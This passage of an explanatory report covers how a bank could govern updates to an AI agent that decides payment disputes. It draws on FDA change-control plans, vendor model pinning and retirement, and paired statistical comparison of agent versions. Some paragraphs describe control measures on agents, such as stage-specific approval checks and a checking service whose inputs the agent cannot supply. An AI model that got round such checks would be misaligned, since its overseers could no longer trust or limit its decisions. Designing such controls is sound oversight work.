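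In Zhang and Zhang's most difficult case, a coding agent edits and tests a program, then publishes the result to a shared repository. Its model, tools and credentials stay the same throughout, so a fingerprint would match, but publishing affects other people's work. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat the stage of the task as part of what the user approved, and would require a separate check before the agent moves to a more consequential stage.

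The dispute agent could make a similar move. Suppose a customer objects to a denial, and the bank's software sends the objection back to the agent. The agent reads the same file and can send another denial with the same tool. The customer could ask the bank to reconsider the first denial, but the second may be the bank's final answer. Calder's experts tested only first decisions. She can have the checking service look up whether a claim is new or an objection, and refuse any denial the agent issues on an objection. The agent must not supply that information.

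### Planned changes to medical devices

Developers of medical AI also want to improve their systems without repeating the whole approval process. In the US, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a law of December 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends three parts:

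- The description of modifications specifies each planned change and the performance the developer expects from it.
- The modification protocol sets out how the developer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It includes pass marks that the developer fixes beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the developer will reduce the risks.

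The FDA (2025) issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025, with the same three parts.

A change needs no new submission if the authorised plan describes it and the developer follows the protocol. For example, a developer might plan to retrain software that reads lung scans to also work with another brand of scanner. If the retrained software meets every pass mark in the protocol, the developer documents the change and installs it. If it misses one and the developer installs it anyway, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

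According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), a plan can cover new inputs, retraining, and slight extensions of use, such as adding a group of patients. It cannot cover a different intended use or a change that introduces new risks. For example, the lung software's developer could not use its plan to add heart disease diagnosis.

One developer has used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out in patients without it. The developer used different patients for training and testing, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

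The FDA doesn't require developers to file a plan, and most have not. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. These figures don't show how many updates followed or whether patients benefited.

A plan can also only cover changes that the developer foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses an EU proposal to introduce such plans, argues that developers of innovative AI often can't predict at submission what they will change.

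### What a bank could adopt

A bank can borrow the practice of writing down the permitted changes, tests and pass marks before anyone sees the results. Calder's plan might let engineers revise the agent's instructions on subscription disputes, as long as the new version makes no more errors than the old one on stored claims. Giving the agent a new tool would fall outside the plan and need a new approval.

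Calder should compare each update with both the latest version and the one she first approved, to guard against gradual decline. Three successive updates that each added 80 wrong decisions a month would all pass a limit of 100, but together they would add 240. The FDA has a similar rule for some device developers, who seek authorisation by comparing a new device with one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA authorised before those changes.

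Other parts of the arrangement transfer poorly to banks. The FDA reviews a developer's plan and can punish departures from it, whereas no US supervisor authorises a bank's dispute agent before use. The bank's independent risk reviewer would have to review the plan instead, with much less power over the builders than the FDA has. A device developer also usually controls the retraining, but a bank that rents a model cannot describe changes that its vendor has not yet decided on.

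The technology differs too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) noted that most authorised AI devices used fixed algorithms and that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. The FDA's experience is therefore of little help in judging updates to a language model that sends letters and moves money.

In the EU, a similar mechanism already extends beyond medicine. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider described the change in advance as part of the initial assessment. This could apply to systems that assess creditworthiness or set life insurance prices. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be.

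### Vendor updates and retirement dates

Vendors often offer a model under two names. An alias is a general name that may later point to a newer version, while a pinned version carries a date and is meant to stay the same. If the dispute agent uses an alias, its model can change without anyone at the bank changing a setting. Calder should insist on a pinned version, although Zhang and Zhang warn that customers may still be unable to see some changes a provider makes.

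The bank can look for silent changes by rerunning 200 stored claims a day, drawn at random from 2,000, and comparing the agent's answers with those saved when the bank approved it. If an unchanged agent reverses 1% of its decisions by chance when rerun, an alarm set at seven or more reversals a day would go off falsely about once every eight months. If an update raised the reversal rate to 3%, the alarm would go off on about two days in five, so the bank would probably notice within a week.

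Pinning delays a change of model but doesn't prevent it. As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI's deprecation notice lists the pinned version gpt-5-2025-08-07 for shutdown on 11 December. OpenAI announced the date on 11 June and now recommends gpt-6.1-sol as the replacement. An earlier copy of the entry, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification needed*, recommended gpt-5.5. A bank that had started testing gpt-5.5 would have had to decide whether to continue or start again with gpt-6.1-sol.

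OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for a specialised variant, but it may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It can move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining in the notice why the six-month minimum doesn't apply. Calder's experts would need more than three months to check another 3,000 credits.

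Customers may have to replace more than the model. Fine-tuned versions, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, shut down when the base model does. OpenAI is also withdrawing its stored prompts and evaluation tools on 30 November, 11 days before the GPT-5 shutdown. A bank that kept its instructions and tests there would have to move both while comparing models.

Retirement also removes the version engineers would restore after a fault. Suppose version 2 of the dispute agent runs on a model the vendor shuts down on 1 June, and version 3 runs on the replacement. If employees discover a fault in version 3 on 2 June, the bank may still have all of version 2's files, but the model they call is no longer available. The bank's ten remaining employees could decide claims for about 18 days before missing a deadline.

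The bank should therefore record a shutdown date beside every version it keeps for rollback. Before that date, it could approve a second version that uses another vendor's model, or arrange to run a model on its own computers. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Engineers should also save the old version's answers to all the stored claims while it still works, so that they can compare them with a new version's answers later.

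### Comparing two versions on the same claims

Suppose the bank has set aside 2,000 claims that the builders never used to adjust the agent. Engineers run the old and new versions of the agent on all of them, and the two disagree on 60. Experts who don't know which version made which decision find the new one right in 35 cases and the old one right in 25.

If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the standard error of the difference would be √60, or about 7.7. The result is

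(35 − 25) ÷ √60 ≈ 1.3

A difference of 1.3 standard errors is too small to show an improvement, because statisticians usually require about two. Two equally good versions would differ by ten or more errors about one time in four. Over 20,000 claims a month, the best estimate is 100 fewer wrong decisions, but the plausible range is from about 250 fewer to 50 more.

Comparing the versions on the same claims means the experts read only 60 files, which takes 20 hours and costs about $800. Reading all 2,000 would cost nearly $27,000.

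When a vendor is retiring the old model, Calder only needs to know that the new version isn't much worse, which was also part of the Fibresolve test. If she had decided beforehand to accept at most 100 extra wrong decisions a month, the new version would pass, because the plausible increase is at most about 50.

But Calder has a separate maximum for each type of error, so the new version must also stay within the maximum for wrong denials. Suppose the old version's 35 errors in the disputed cases were 30 wrong payments and five wrong denials, while the new version's 25 were five wrong payments and 20 wrong denials. The new version would then make about 250 fewer wrong payments a month, but wrong denials would rise from about 200 to 350. Calder's maximum is 250, so she should reject it.

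The new version may not have caused all 60 disagreements. If the old version reverses 1% of its decisions when engineers run it twice, about 20 of the 2,000 answers would differ even without the change. Engineers should measure this rate first.

With only $800 at stake, Calder has little reason to let another AI model, rather than her experts, decide which version is right. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for AI judges, and proposes using independent clinical evidence to decide whether a change that such a judge selects reaches patients.

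The experts read only the claims on which the two versions disagree, so they will miss errors that both versions make. At a 3% error rate, the old version would get about 60 of the 2,000 claims wrong, but the comparison exposed only 35 of these errors. The other 25 or so are among the 1,940 claims on which the versions agree. For about $5,300, experts could read a random 400 of those claims and would expect to find around five errors. Five errors are too few to measure the error rate precisely, but they may reveal a rule that both versions misread.
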